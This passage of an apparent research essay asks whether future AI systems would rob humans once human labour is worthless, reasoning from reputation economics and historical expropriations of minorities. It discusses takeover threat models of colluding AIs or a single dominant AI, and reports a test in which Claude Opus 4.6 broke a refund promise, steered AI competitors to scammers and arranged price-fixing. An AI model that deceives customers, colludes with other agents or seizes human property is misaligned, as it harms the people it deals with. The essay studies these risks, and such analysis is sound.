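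These are good reasons to think that AIs will not coordinate perfectly, but they could profit from robbing humans without perfect coordination. If humans own 10 percent of all wealth, robbing them is profitable even if the AIs see an 8 or 9 percent chance that the line will move and ruin the AIs themselves. If humans own 0.1 percent, the AIs must be more than 99.9 percent sure that the line will hold, and hidden back doors or changing values could easily leave them less sure than that. Assadi's replies are therefore much stronger once humans own only a tiny part of a very large economy.

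Assadi's argument also works only if AIs trust one another enough to have a working system of property but would lose that trust if they saw other AIs rob humans.

Poor coordination could even start a robbery that no AI would have planned. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property even if doing so was not quite rational, and that others would then have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system. They would do that only if they already saw robbing humans as an attack on it.

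His last reply is that AIs may never form a single group. He sees no sign that today's AIs have an alien culture, and says most leading models' values are much closer to his own than the average person's are. He expects future states to have different mixtures of humans and AIs, and expects wars and revolutions to continue among them. Once human labor is worthless, the rival coalitions might consist entirely of AIs.

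Divisions among the strong help the weak most when one side gains by defending the weak. Humans in a coalition of humans and AIs would be fairly safe while they contributed something useful, such as the chip factories they owned. But a coalition might also seize those factories to win its war. If the coalitions consisted only of AIs, each might try to capture human property before the other did.

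Assadi takes the colonization of Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have served the conquerors' interests. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers killed many of the island's people, and the colonial authorities removed most of the survivors. He stresses that the gap in technology was huge, that the two sides shared no legal system, and that the Tasmanians had no authority with which the settlers could negotiate. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they were suddenly confronted by a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs. The Tasmanian case is much less relevant if AI develops gradually inside human institutions, though the gap in ability could eventually become just as large.

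### An AI without rivals

One AI might also gain a decisive lead and control the world, and then it would have no other insiders to reassure. Yudkowsky and Soares find this plausible but hard to predict. They count many copies as a single AI if the copies all work toward the same end and do not seriously compete. Assadi concedes that property rights would not help against such an AI, and likes the idea of making companies pay punitive damages if they come close to setting off runaway self-improvement.

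His estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance applies to that kind of runaway progress. But the number of separate AIs, as Yudkowsky and Soares define them, could be small even if progress were gradual. If most of the world's AIs were copies of three or four models, and all the copies of each model worked toward the same end, there would be only three or four insiders, no matter how many computers they used. They could agree on how to divide human property, and watch one another afterwards, much more easily than the millions of independent AIs whose mutual fear is supposed to protect us.

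## Does cheating outsiders damage a party's reputation among insiders?

The farmer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example can take his hens' eggs without alarming his neighbors, but if he refused to pay a hired hand, some of them might lock their doors. He takes nothing from the neighbors in either case, so their response depends on how they then expect him to treat them.

Cheating an outsider damages a stronger party's reputation among insiders only if they hear of it, take it as a sign of how the party will treat them, and can stop dealing with that party. News of a robbery would probably travel fast among AIs, but it is less clear whether they would take the robbery of a human as a sign that they could be robbed too.

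A breach reveals little if people who are loyal to insiders commit it as readily as people who would cheat anyone. Suppose an insider thinks there is a chance *p* that his trading partner is a general cheat, who would rob insiders too. The partner then cheats an outsider. Let *a* be the probability that a general cheat would do this, and *b* the probability that someone loyal to insiders would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the partner is a general cheat is now

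*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose an insider sees his partner cheat an outsider. Beforehand, the chance that the partner was disloyal, meaning willing to cheat insiders, was 5 percent (*p*), and the chance that a disloyal partner would cheat an outsider is 90 percent (*a*). If only one loyal partner in ten would cheat an outsider, the chance that this partner is disloyal rises to about 32 percent. If nine in ten would, it stays at 5 percent. If an honest deal earns the insider 10 and a crooked one costs him 50, he should leave once the chance of being cheated is above one in six. He therefore leaves in the first case and stays in the second. In the second case his partner has a group-bounded reputation, which is a reputation for honesty that depends only on how a party treats insiders.

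### Letters among the Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, sent goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could easily keep part of the proceeds and report a bad market. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the traders kept agents honest by forming a coalition and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member. He drew on letters and other papers that survived in a Cairo synagogue.

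Greif argues that members shunned a cheat because he was expensive to employ. Suppose an agent can steal 50 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If he expects to work every year from now on, his future wages are worth nine times his yearly wage, so about 5.6 a year is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat might expect only one more year's work, worth 0.9 of a year's wage to him, so a merchant would have to offer about 55.6 to keep him honest. Even a merchant who cares nothing for the victim therefore prefers an agent with a clean record.

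The traders worried about what others wrote about them. Christopher Faille, reviewing a later book by Greif, retells the complaint of Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily. Sumhun had asked an associate in Old Cairo to pay two of his creditors there. The associate did not, and the creditors were sending letters around the Mediterranean condemning Sumhun.

Reputation within a group doesn't protect a merchant whose complaints the members ignore. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that the risk of losing standing in a group can keep a person honest toward each member, even where any two people rarely meet. An outsider can't rely on that. In 1261, Flemish wool buyers agreed to protect only merchants in their alliance. If an English seller cheated one of them and would not make amends, no present or future member would trade with him.

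Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie doubt that the Maghribi coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* they argue that none of Greif's examples demonstrates one, that the traders also used courts, and that some of them belonged to a looser web of trusted associates without clear membership. Greif replied that the traders' papers show thousands of agency relations but include fewer than six court documents that might concern disputes over them. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the line between insiders and outsiders was blurred, and news that a trader had cheated an outsider could have damaged his reputation more than Greif's theory allows.

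### Why a ruler feared the guild and not the merchant

A medieval ruler could seize a visiting merchant's goods, and the merchant's countrymen were usually too far away to fight for him. The merchant could threaten not to return, but *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) explains why that threat fails once a town has attracted enough trade. Greif develops the argument in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

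When trade is at its most valuable level, losing one merchant barely reduces its total value. Suppose 1,000 merchants visit a city and their trade is worth 1,000,000 a year. If only a share *s* of them come, it is worth 1,000,000 × (2*s* − *s*²). The city charges a toll of 10 percent and spends 4 percent on protecting the merchants, so it keeps 60,000 a year. If it fails to protect one merchant, it saves 40. If he then stays away forever, the value of trade falls by 1 a year and the city's income by 0.06, a total loss of 0.54 at a discount factor of 0.9. If four friends stay away with him, the city loses 13.5, which is still less than the 40 it saves by cheating him.

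A guild that could call all the merchants away would cost the city 60,000 a year, or 540,000 in total. Even if the guild had only one chance in a thousand of finding out about a single cheated merchant, the expected loss would be 540, far more than the 40 saved. In general, if *τ* is the toll rate, *c* the cost of protection per unit of trade and δ the city's discount factor, the guild's threat works when

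*c* ≤ (*τ* − *c*) × δ/(1 − δ).

Here the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.54. The guild makes the city treat each merchant as if he brought in an average share of its income, even though the city would lose almost nothing if he alone left.

The guild also has to stop its own members from breaking an embargo. Few merchants come during an embargo, so each one is valuable to the city, which has good reason to treat those who break it well. Greif concludes that when a ruler robs some merchants and drives them away, his promises to the remaining merchants become more believable, because each of them is now worth more to him. Robbing outsiders could therefore strengthen a party's reputation among insiders.

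In 1280 German merchants and most of the other foreign traders in Bruges moved their business to Aardenburg to protest against the city's abuses, and they returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then kept its word to the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but went on abusing the Germans, who came from many small towns and could not hold one another to a joint decision. The other foreigners did not leave again on the Germans' behalf. The Germans later became able to discipline their own members. In 1284 several German towns imposed an embargo on Norway and shut the merchants of Bremen, who had refused to take part, out of their trading stations abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without the other foreigners, and the city respected their rights for decades afterwards.

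Greif reads such episodes as evidence that guilds needed power over their members. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need an internal mechanism to enforce embargoes. On either view, a merchant's safety depended on his guild membership.

Robbing one city's merchants sometimes frightened away merchants from another. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese. Genoa imposed an embargo and lifted it after he promised compensation, but he broke his promise, and people robbed and killed the Genoese who returned. When a later ruler invited both the Genoese and the Venetians back, neither would come without guarantees that he could not give. The Venetians were Genoa's rivals, but as Italian merchants in a foreign city they could easily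 imagine the same thing happening to them.

### Double standards that nobody hid

Some societies have written different rules for outsiders. Deuteronomy forbids an Israelite to charge interest to a fellow Israelite but permits him to charge it to a foreigner. It also tells creditors to release their neighbors' debts every seventh year but lets them keep collecting from foreigners. A lender who followed these rules didn't alarm his neighbors, because they expected him to do so. But he also broke no promise, since the foreigner knew about the interest before he borrowed. The rules show that people can offer outsiders worse terms without losing their neighbors' trust, but not that they can break agreements with outsiders without losing it.

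In 1414 Sigismund, king of Germany and Hungary, promised safe conduct to Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher accused of heresy, so that Hus could defend his views before a church council at Constance. The cardinals imprisoned Hus within a month of his arrival. Sigismund protested but then gave way, breaking his promise, and Hus died at the stake in July 1415. That September the council declared that a ruler's safe conduct could not stop the church from trying a heretic, and that a ruler who had done what he could to honor it had no further obligation. Critics summarized this as the doctrine that promises to heretics need not be kept. Catholic writers denied that the council had taught anything so broad.

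People judged Sigismund's breach of Hus's safe conduct by whether they could see themselves in Hus's place. Catholic rulers went on dealing with Sigismund, and the pope crowned him emperor in 1433. In Bohemia, 452 nobles put their seals to a protest. When Sigismund inherited the Bohemian crown in 1419, much of the country took up arms against him, and it did not accept him as king until 1436. The Bohemians also had religious and national grievances, so the breach was only part of the reason. Protestants still remembered it more than a century later. In 1552 the Council of Trent offered them a safe conduct that expressly set aside the decrees of Constance.

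The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected such double standards in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He held that people of different religions can make binding treaties because all human beings share the right to do so. He argued that enemies remain human, and that anyone who can reason can acquire a right through a promise. He also wrote that good faith holds together both individual states and the wider society of states.

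Grotius's argument from reason would cover even Hume's weaker creatures, who could reason but could not resist. But that argument only establishes a duty. His warning about the society of states is a prediction, which comes true only if onlookers see a broken promise to a heretic as a threat to promises in general. Most Catholic rulers of Sigismund's time apparently did not see it that way.

### Which investors take fright

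Rachel Wellhausen argues in *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) that a government that breaks a contract with a foreign company mostly alarms other companies from the same country, whereas many economists expect it to scare off foreign investors in general. Companies from the same country depend on the same treaties and diplomatic relations with the host government, so they can learn about their own risks from how a compatriot is treated. They can also ask the same embassy for help. A company from elsewhere has less reason to worry and may be glad to see a competitor go.

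The book's opening chapter, *Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World*, describes a case from Ukraine. In 2009 a fire at a Russian-owned casino killed nine people, and the government ordered all gambling businesses to close. A day later, almost half of the country's casinos seemed to be open again, including other branches of the Russian company. An Estonian company with twenty-four casinos stayed closed, as the law required, and decided to liquidate after twenty-seven days. It estimated its losses at about $28 million.

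By 2012, Argentina had still not paid two American companies the $300 million that arbitrators had awarded them years earlier. The United States suspended trade benefits, but other investors' governments did not publicly back it. Later that year, Argentina nationalized a large Spanish-owned energy company. Spain stopped importing Argentine biodiesel, and the European Union passed a non-binding resolution. Within months, Argentina was looking for new investors in Britain and elsewhere.

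Wellhausen tested the pattern statistically in her dissertation, *When Governments Break Contracts* (2012). She followed investment from 1998 to 2008 in 2,524 pairs of countries, each made up of a richer home country and an emerging host economy. She treated it as a sign of a broken contract when a company publicly sued the host government before international arbitrators. She compared each pair with itself over time, allowing for economic growth, trade, political institutions and other influences.

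In the year after a lawsuit, investment from the suing company's home country fell by $28.3 million on average. Lawsuits by companies from other countries had no significant effect. The estimated fall was $15 million when counting lawsuits from the previous two years and $46.8 million when counting those from the previous five. Adding controls for trade agreements or military disputes left far fewer observations, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The direction of the result is therefore better supported than its size. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure, because many companies settle quietly or leave without suing.

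If only compatriots react, a government can afford more breaches when its investors come from many countries. Wellhausen measured this variety with an index often used for market concentration. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of foreign investment that each nationality holds, the effective number of nationalities is

1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Wellhausen measures the diversity of investors' nationalities with a number that equals 2 when two nationalities each hold half of the foreign investment and about 1.5 when they hold 80 and 20 percent. Across 52 countries from 1990 to 2008, a rise of one in this number went with a rise of 0.115 on a 12-point scale of expected risk to contracts. Wellhausen calls the effects large, but this one is about 1 percent of the scale. The explanation resembles Greif's account of the lone merchant, because a government with many kinds of investor loses little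 if one kind leaves. A larger total stock of foreign investment went with lower risk.

She also conducted 161 interviews between 2009 and 2013, mostly about Ukraine, Moldova and Romania. Investors in Moldova came from fewer countries than those in Romania and lobbied more effectively against breaches. Several prominent contracts were broken in Romania.

Companies of any nationality can also have a reason to defend a foreign company they do business with. Leslie Johns and Wellhausen, in *Under One Roof* (2016), argue that a government that breaks a contract with one company also hurts the companies that supply it or buy from it. They lose money whatever they think of the government's honesty, so they have a reason to press the government to keep its word, and a company with many such links is safer than one with few.

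Wellhausen's results give humans another reason to hold their property under the same laws as AIs, because AIs could then learn about their own risks from a breach against a human. Links like those between companies could also protect humans who no longer worked, if AIs leased land from them or had lent them money, but only where AIs could not easily replace them.

### Two kinds of law in Nazi Germany

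Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labor lawyer, practiced in Berlin until he fled Germany in 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941), he described Germany as having two systems of rule. In the Normative State, courts applied statutes and enforced contracts, so businesses could plan around them. In the Prerogative State, the party and the police acted without legal limits. The Prerogative State also decided which cases to take for itself, so courts protected people only as long as the regime allowed it.

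Even the courts protected Jews less and less. The film company Ufa had a contract involving the director Erik Charell that let it withdraw if illness, death or a similar cause kept him from working. In 1936 Germany's highest court held that his being Jewish was such a cause, using the form of contract law to take away the protection it normally gave.

Non-Jewish industrialists fared much better. In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006), the economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner found that industrial firms still had wide freedom to decide what to produce and where to invest, even though the state rationed materials and licensed investment. When the state wanted a factory for war production, it generally offered the firm a choice of contracts instead of forcing it to build. They argue that this was partly because the regime believed private ownership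 made industry more efficient.

During the same years, the government drove Jews out of business. A decree of June 1938 defined which firms counted as Jewish, and another in December let officials force their owners to sell. In terms of Bayes' rule, *b* was close to 1. The regime had announced whom it would rob, so other owners learned little about their own prospects when it did. Many of them also saw a chance to buy a competitor cheaply, even if firms that lost Jewish managers later did worse.

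In 2009 the historian Peter Hayes argued that Buchheim and Scherner understated coercion, because firms made their choices within limits that the regime set and knew what could happen if they refused. Some strong examples support him. In 1933 the Air Ministry threatened the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, who was not Jewish, with prosecution for treason until he gave up his patents and most of his company. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped to finance Hitler's rise, lost his German property after he opposed the war and fled in 1939.

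Buchheim and Scherner treat such seizures as exceptions. A 1937 episode fits both views. The Ruhr steel companies did not want to invest in low-grade iron ore at Salzgitter, so Hermann Göring set up a state company to mine it. He made the steel companies give up their ore claims there but let them keep their steelworks.

Industrialists' continued investment is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems. Germany had restricted the movement of money abroad since 1931, so an owner who feared he would be next could not easily move his capital elsewhere. He might have built a new factory without trusting the regime, because cooperating looked safer than refusing. The case does show that a state can take nearly everything from one group while most other owners keep their firms and go on doing business with that state.

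### How AIs have treated AI and human partners

Experiments have begun to test whether AIs favor one another. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues adapted a method that tests for discrimination by giving employers matched job applications. They asked language models to choose between pairs of consumer products, scientific papers or films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model.

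The models usually chose the item that a language model had described. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the product descriptions, it chose the products it had described nearly nine times in ten. A small group of human raters chose them a little more than a third of the time. The differences were smaller for papers and films.

A preference like this could hurt human sellers in a market where AIs do the buying, even if no AI broke a promise. But nobody told the models who had written each description, so they may have favored a familiar style rather than AI authorship itself. A buyer who prefers one style may still pay every seller he owes. The models in the study are also several generations old.

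Simulated businesses come closer to testing whether promises are kept. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock by email, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Andon Labs reported that the model had earned a record average balance of about $8,000 and had cheated. For example, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance.

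In another version of the test, several AI agents run competing machines and can write to one another. Earlier models tended to help when a competitor asked for advice. When competitors asked Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it gave them the contact details of scammers. It also persuaded them to fix prices. So it cheated both simulated humans and AI competitors, and cooperated with those competitors when that was profitable. This is little evidence that AIs would deal honestly with one another. Nor would their dishonesty toward one another protect humans, because AIs that cheat anyone for profit would already have little mutual trust to lose by robbing humans. However, a model that suspected it was in a simulation might behave differently where real people would lose money.

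*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, 2024) tested whether AIs can use reputation at all. Twelve copies of a model took turns giving resources to one another, and the receiver got twice what the giver gave up. Before deciding how much to give, the giver saw how the receiver had recently treated others. The most successful half survived into the next generation, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o did not. Some AIs could sustain cooperation by looking at how a partner had treated third parties, but those third parties were all copies of the same model rather than outsiders.

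A more direct test would let an AI choose between two possible partners after showing it that one had cheated a human and the other had cheated an AI. If it avoided only the partner that had cheated an AI, its trust would be group-bounded. None of these three experiments offered that choice.

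## Which rich but politically weak minorities were expropriated, and which were not

A ruler who can rob a minority without losing anyone else's trust needs some other reason to leave its wealth alone. Many rich but politically weak minorities have lived under such rulers. Some lost everything, while others kept most of their wealth.

### Lenders a king could replace

Medieval kings often owed money to people they could easily rob. Edward I of England expelled the Jews in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them. Four years later he seized the assets of the Riccardi, Italian bankers who had financed him for two decades. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of July 22, 1306, on the orders of Philip IV. The following year Philip arrested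 the Knights Templar, a military order that also acted as a bank. In the 1340s Edward III of England stopped repaying two large Florentine companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi.

Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, tried to explain the timing of such seizures without assuming that kings or their victims were irrational. He treated each relationship as a self-enforcing agreement, so lenders were fairly safe while the king had no other lenders and in danger once someone could replace them. On this account, the arrival of Italian bankers made England's Jews dispensable. Veitch put the Jews' total wealth in 1274 at no more than about £6,000, whereas Italian merchants bought over £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

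Suppose a group of lenders pays a king 3,000 a year, and he could seize 20,000 from them today. At a discount factor of 0.9, their future payments are worth 27,000 to him, so he leaves them alone. But if a rival group would pay him 2,000 a year once the first group was gone, robbing the first group would cost him only 1,000 a year. That loss is equivalent to 9,000 today, so he seizes the 20,000.

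The economist Yoram Barzel thought Veitch had left out part of the problem. A king who repays only while his new loans exceed his interest payments will eventually default, since nobody can keep lending ever larger sums, and lenders who foresee this should refuse to lend. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, argued that Jewish lenders had some protection because they lent mostly to the king's subjects, and the king taxed their profits. The church forbade Christians to charge interest, so a king who seized the loans could collect the principal but could not continue the lending business himself.

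If the Jewish lenders' capital is 100 and they pay the king 20 a year in tax, he gains by seizing the capital only if it would be worth more than 20 a year to him. A war might make it worth 30 a year to him, or untaxed rivals might take so many customers that the Jewish lenders could pay him only 5. In Barzel's theory, either change could lead to confiscation.

Christian lenders were also at risk. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin 2015) recounts how, starting in the mid-thirteenth century, rulers across western Europe repeatedly banished foreigners who lent at interest, most of them Christians from northern Italy. The Templars, a Christian order, answered directly to the pope. He could not save them from Philip IV of France, but when he dissolved the order in 1312 he gave most of its property to another order, the Hospitallers, and Philip had to settle for a large payment.

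### From protection to expulsion in England

England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in the mid-thirteenth century, out of around 4 million people. In 1190 a mob in York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of debts owed to them. Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, explains that the royal government responded by registering every loan a Jew made. Officials kept copies in locked chests in the main towns, and gave the keys to two Christians and two Jews. An office called the Exchequer of the Jewry made borrowers pay, so Jewish lenders could collect their debts more easily than Christian lenders could.

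The king could also see from the same records how much each lender was worth. He could demand a tallage, a tax he set as he pleased, and in the 1230s he usually asked for about £3,000 and allowed several years for payment. Olson's stationary bandit would do the same. But Henry III needed money for foreign wars, and parliament had granted him no new taxes since 1237. In 1241 he sent officials to seal the chests and list their contents, and demanded £13,333. Three years later, before the Jews had finished paying, he demanded another £40,000.

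To raise the cash, lenders called in loans early and sold others at deep discounts, often to courtiers. When borrowers could not pay, the buyers took their land. Many smaller landowners came to hate the system, and during the civil war of the 1260s rebels massacred Jews in London and several other towns and destroyed the loan records.

Koyama argues that the king could make believable promises to his barons because they had their own soldiers and castles. The Jews had no such means of enforcing his promises. Legally, they and all their goods belonged to him. They also could not threaten to leave, as the zinc producers in Thompson's example could, because Henry forbade it. When one of their leaders, Elias of London, escaped with the bonds that recorded his loans, the king prosecuted him for carrying off royal property.

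By the 1270s the Jews had little left to tax. In 1275 Edward I agreed to ban them from lending at interest, and parliament granted him a tax on wool exports in return. Many went on lending because most other trades were closed to them. In 1289 Edward was again short of money and needed parliament's help, but he had a reputation for breaking his promises. Koyama argues that he had to expel the Jews to convince parliament that he would never revive their lending and tax it. In 1290 he expelled them and got a tax assessed at more than £116,000, the largest that any medieval English king received.

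Historians do not know the exact terms of this bargain, but it explains the timing better than greed or bigotry alone would. Edward gained little from the property itself, since he gave many of the houses to supporters and never collected most of the £20,000 in debts he took over. Parliament was already limiting the king's power, but the Jews were not represented in it, and its members wanted them expelled.

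Koyama also disputes Veitch's claim that Italian bankers replaced the Jews, because the Italians lent only to a small elite, not to ordinary borrowers. This seems right, but part of Veitch's explanation still holds. The king valued the Jews for the taxes they paid, and taxes on wool and other goods could replace that revenue.

### What happened when the summers were cold

The king of France let Jews return in 1315, on condition that they lend money and help raise revenue for him. A series of terrible harvests followed. In 1320 a movement of poor people known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north and then Jews in towns across the south. The king tried to protect the Jews, but massacres took place wherever his authority was weak.

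Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They collected records of 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They matched these with April-to-September temperatures that climate researchers had estimated from tree rings, ice cores and historical documents. They compared each city with itself at different times, allowing for changes that affected all the cities at once.

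In an ordinary five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of suffering an expulsion or pogrom. If the growing seasons of the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. Without the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, which hit many cities at once, it rose only to about 2.5 percent. When the analysis used single years, the estimate was no longer statistically significant after controlling for changes common to all cities. Persecutions were not correlated with temperatures in later years, which makes it less likely that the link with earlier cold is due to chance.

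Anderson and colleagues take antisemitism as given and argue that cold summers made it more dangerous for Jews by causing bad harvests. Hungry people looked for someone to blame or rob, and rulers who were losing revenue had more reason to join the persecution or allow it. One degree of cooling raised the chance of persecution by about 4.5 percentage points in places where no well-established local state ruled most of the territory, compared with 2.2 elsewhere.

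The study found no sign that legal limits on the ruler protected Jews. If anything, cold weather had a larger effect where rulers faced stronger limits. The English king's bargain with parliament shows how that could happen, but one country cannot explain the pattern across a continent.

After about 1600, cold summers no longer made persecution more likely. In Germany the rate of persecution fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level, though in Poland it hardly changed. Anderson and colleagues attribute the change partly to better grain markets, which meant a local harvest failure raised prices less, and partly to stronger states, which could put down riots and had other sources of revenue. They could not test the role of stronger states directly over the whole period because reliable tax figures start too late. The Nazi government later used the power of a modern state to rob and murder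 a minority far more thoroughly than any medieval mob had.

In *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, a study of the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017) argue that people are more likely to turn on a minority after a disaster. But if the disaster kills so many that the survivors badly need the minority's skills, persecution may become less likely again. This extends Veitch's point about replaceable lenders to a whole town.

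### A seizure in the form of a tax

In November 1942 the Turkish parliament passed a single tax on wealth, officially to pay for the wartime army and reduce inflation. The law did not mention religion, but *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey* (Ağır and Artunç 2017) describes how officials drew up separate lists for non-Muslims, mainly Greeks, Armenians and Jews. Under the rule for the largest group of taxpayers, Muslims owed an eighth of their previous year's income and non-Muslims owed half.

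Officials had few records of what people earned, so they often guessed. A Greek merchant who had earned 8,000 lira would owe 4,000. But if the tax office guessed 16,000, he would owe 8,000, his entire income for the year. He had two weeks to pay in cash and no court to appeal to. If he failed, the state could seize his belongings and those of relatives who lived with him, and send him to a labor camp. Taxpayers sent more than 24,000 petitions, but these reduced the total demand of 465 million lira by only about 4 percent. In Istanbul, non-Muslims had to pay 83 percent of the total.

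Foreigners in Turkey fared much better. The prime minister presented the tax as a way to get them out of Turkish markets too, but after their consulates protested, the government gave them the same rate as Muslims. Many foreigners had visible businesses and faced the same nationalist government as the local Greeks and Jews, but they also had governments willing to protest on their behalf. This comparison isolates the effect of outside protection unusually well because the same officials administered the same tax in the same year.

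Ağır and Artunç followed firms in Istanbul from 1926 to 1950. After the tax, many more firms with non-Muslim owners closed, while Muslim firms closed no more often than before. Fewer non-Muslims started businesses and more Muslims did, which suggests that the seizure did not convince Muslims that they might be next. The government also encouraged new Muslim firms by using some of the proceeds to finance them.

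Turkish governments had long wanted a Muslim business class, so they saw replacing non-Muslim merchants as a benefit of the 1942 wealth tax. But Ağır and Artunç (2019) report in *The Wealth Tax of 1942 and the Disappearance of Non-Muslim Enterprises* that the closed firms were older and more productive, and that the firms that replaced them were weaker. Being hard to replace protects a minority only if the ruler recognizes it and cares about the loss.

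### Asians in Uganda and Kenya

Idi Amin, an army officer who had taken power in Uganda in a coup the year before, made a similar choice in August 1972, when he gave most of the country's Asians ninety days to leave. Most of their families had come from India under British rule, and many held British passports. They made up less than 1 percent of the population but owned much of the country's trade and industry, and many Africans resented this. Amin accused them of sabotaging the economy and called the expulsion an economic war.

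Amin at first said that Asians with Ugandan citizenship could stay, but officials rejected many people's papers, and soldiers robbed and threatened others until they fled. Those who left could take only a little money and luggage. The state took over their houses, shops and factories, and he gave many of them to soldiers and political allies.

Uganda's Asians were hard to replace, and the country soon felt their loss. But Amin had suspended parliament and depended on an enlarged army that expected rewards, and the Asians' property gave him something to hand out at once. In Thompson's terms, he acted like a ruler with a low discount factor, one who gives little weight to the future. Britain protested and cut off aid but could not change his mind, and it took in more than 27,000 of the people he expelled.

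Neighboring Kenya also had an Asian minority that ran much of its trade and faced resentment. From 1967 the Kenyan government required noncitizens to apply for work permits and barred them from trading in many places and goods. Tens of thousands left. But the government did not expel the Asians who had taken Kenyan citizenship, and most of them kept their businesses. Kenya's rulers wanted foreign investment, and some had business ties with Asians themselves, which may be why they did not go further. The two countries had inherited similar laws and minorities from the British, so much of the difference probably came from who held power.

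### Redistribution from growth in Malaysia

About a third of Malaysia's people were Chinese in 1969, and on average they were much richer than the Malay majority. In May of that year, after an election in which the governing coalition lost ground, Malay and Chinese crowds fought in Kuala Lumpur. The official count was 196 dead, most of them Chinese, and many observers thought the true number was higher. The government suspended parliament for almost two years and ruled by decree. With the majority angry and the minority rich, this might well have led to mass expropriation.

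In 1971 Malaysia's government began the New Economic Policy. The policy aimed to raise Malays' and other indigenous people's share of company capital from about 2 percent to 30 percent by 1990. They received preference in university places, government jobs, licenses and contracts, and could buy shares at a discount. The government planned to reach its target mainly by giving them a large part of new wealth as the economy grew, without confiscating what others already had.

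Under the plan, only the foreign share of company capital was to shrink, from more than 60 percent in 1970 to 30 percent. Malaysian state funds often reduced it by buying shares from the foreign owners, who were mostly British companies. In 1981 one of these funds took control of Guthrie, a British plantation company, in a few hours of trading on the London Stock Exchange.

Malaysia's economy grew by almost 7 percent a year for two decades, to between three and four times its original size. At that rate, a group could lose half its share and still own almost twice as much as before. According to official figures, the Chinese share of corporate ownership rose from about 27 percent in 1970 to 45 percent, and the Malay share reached about 19 percent. Critics have long disputed these figures, partly because they are based on the face value of company stock rather than its market price.

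The policy did keep many Chinese from getting university places and government contracts that they would have won on merit. A 1975 law also let ministers require larger manufacturers to sell some of their shares to Malays as a condition of getting a license. Some families emigrated. This was closer to gradual, legal loss than to expropriation, and most Chinese owners kept their homes and businesses, as most white South Africans have since 1994.

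The Chinese had too many votes for the government to ignore, and a Chinese party belonged to the governing coalition both before and after the riots. The government's plan also depended on fast economic growth, which required Chinese businesses to invest. Uganda's Asians might also have argued that the economy needed their investment, but they had no party in Amin's government to represent them.

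### Chua's theory of market-dominant minorities

Amy Chua, a law professor at Yale, built a general theory from cases like these in *World on Fire* (2003). She called an ethnic minority that tends to dominate the economy under market conditions a "market-dominant minority". Her examples include the Chinese in much of Southeast Asia, the Lebanese in West Africa and white people in southern Africa. Free markets make such a minority richer, while democracy gives power to a poorer majority that resents the minority. Chua argued that when a country introduces both quickly, politicians can win votes by attacking the minority.

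She expected one of three results. The majority may turn against markets and seize the minority's wealth. The minority may ally with a ruler who protects it by suppressing democracy, as some Chinese tycoons did under President Suharto in Indonesia. Or people may attack the minority itself. As Suharto's rule collapsed in 1998, rioters destroyed thousands of Chinese shops and homes, and many Chinese fled the country.

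Chua's theory helps explain why wealth can endanger a minority, but it is less convincing about the role of democracy. Amin was a dictator, a single party governed Turkey in 1942, and Edward I's parliament represented landowners and towns. Malaysia's Chinese were safer because politicians needed their votes. The economists Dirk Bezemer and Richard Jong-A-Pin (2013) tested Chua's claim about ethnic violence statistically and found support for it in sub-Saharan Africa but not worldwide.

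Other critics question how she describes the minorities. The often repeated claim that the Chinese are about 3 percent of Indonesians and control 70 percent of the private economy rests on weak evidence, and most Chinese Indonesians are shopkeepers or employees, not tycoons. Politicians who want to blame a minority have an interest in exaggerating its wealth and treating it as a single group. Resentment may therefore come partly from these politicians and not only from free markets.

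### The cases side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgments.

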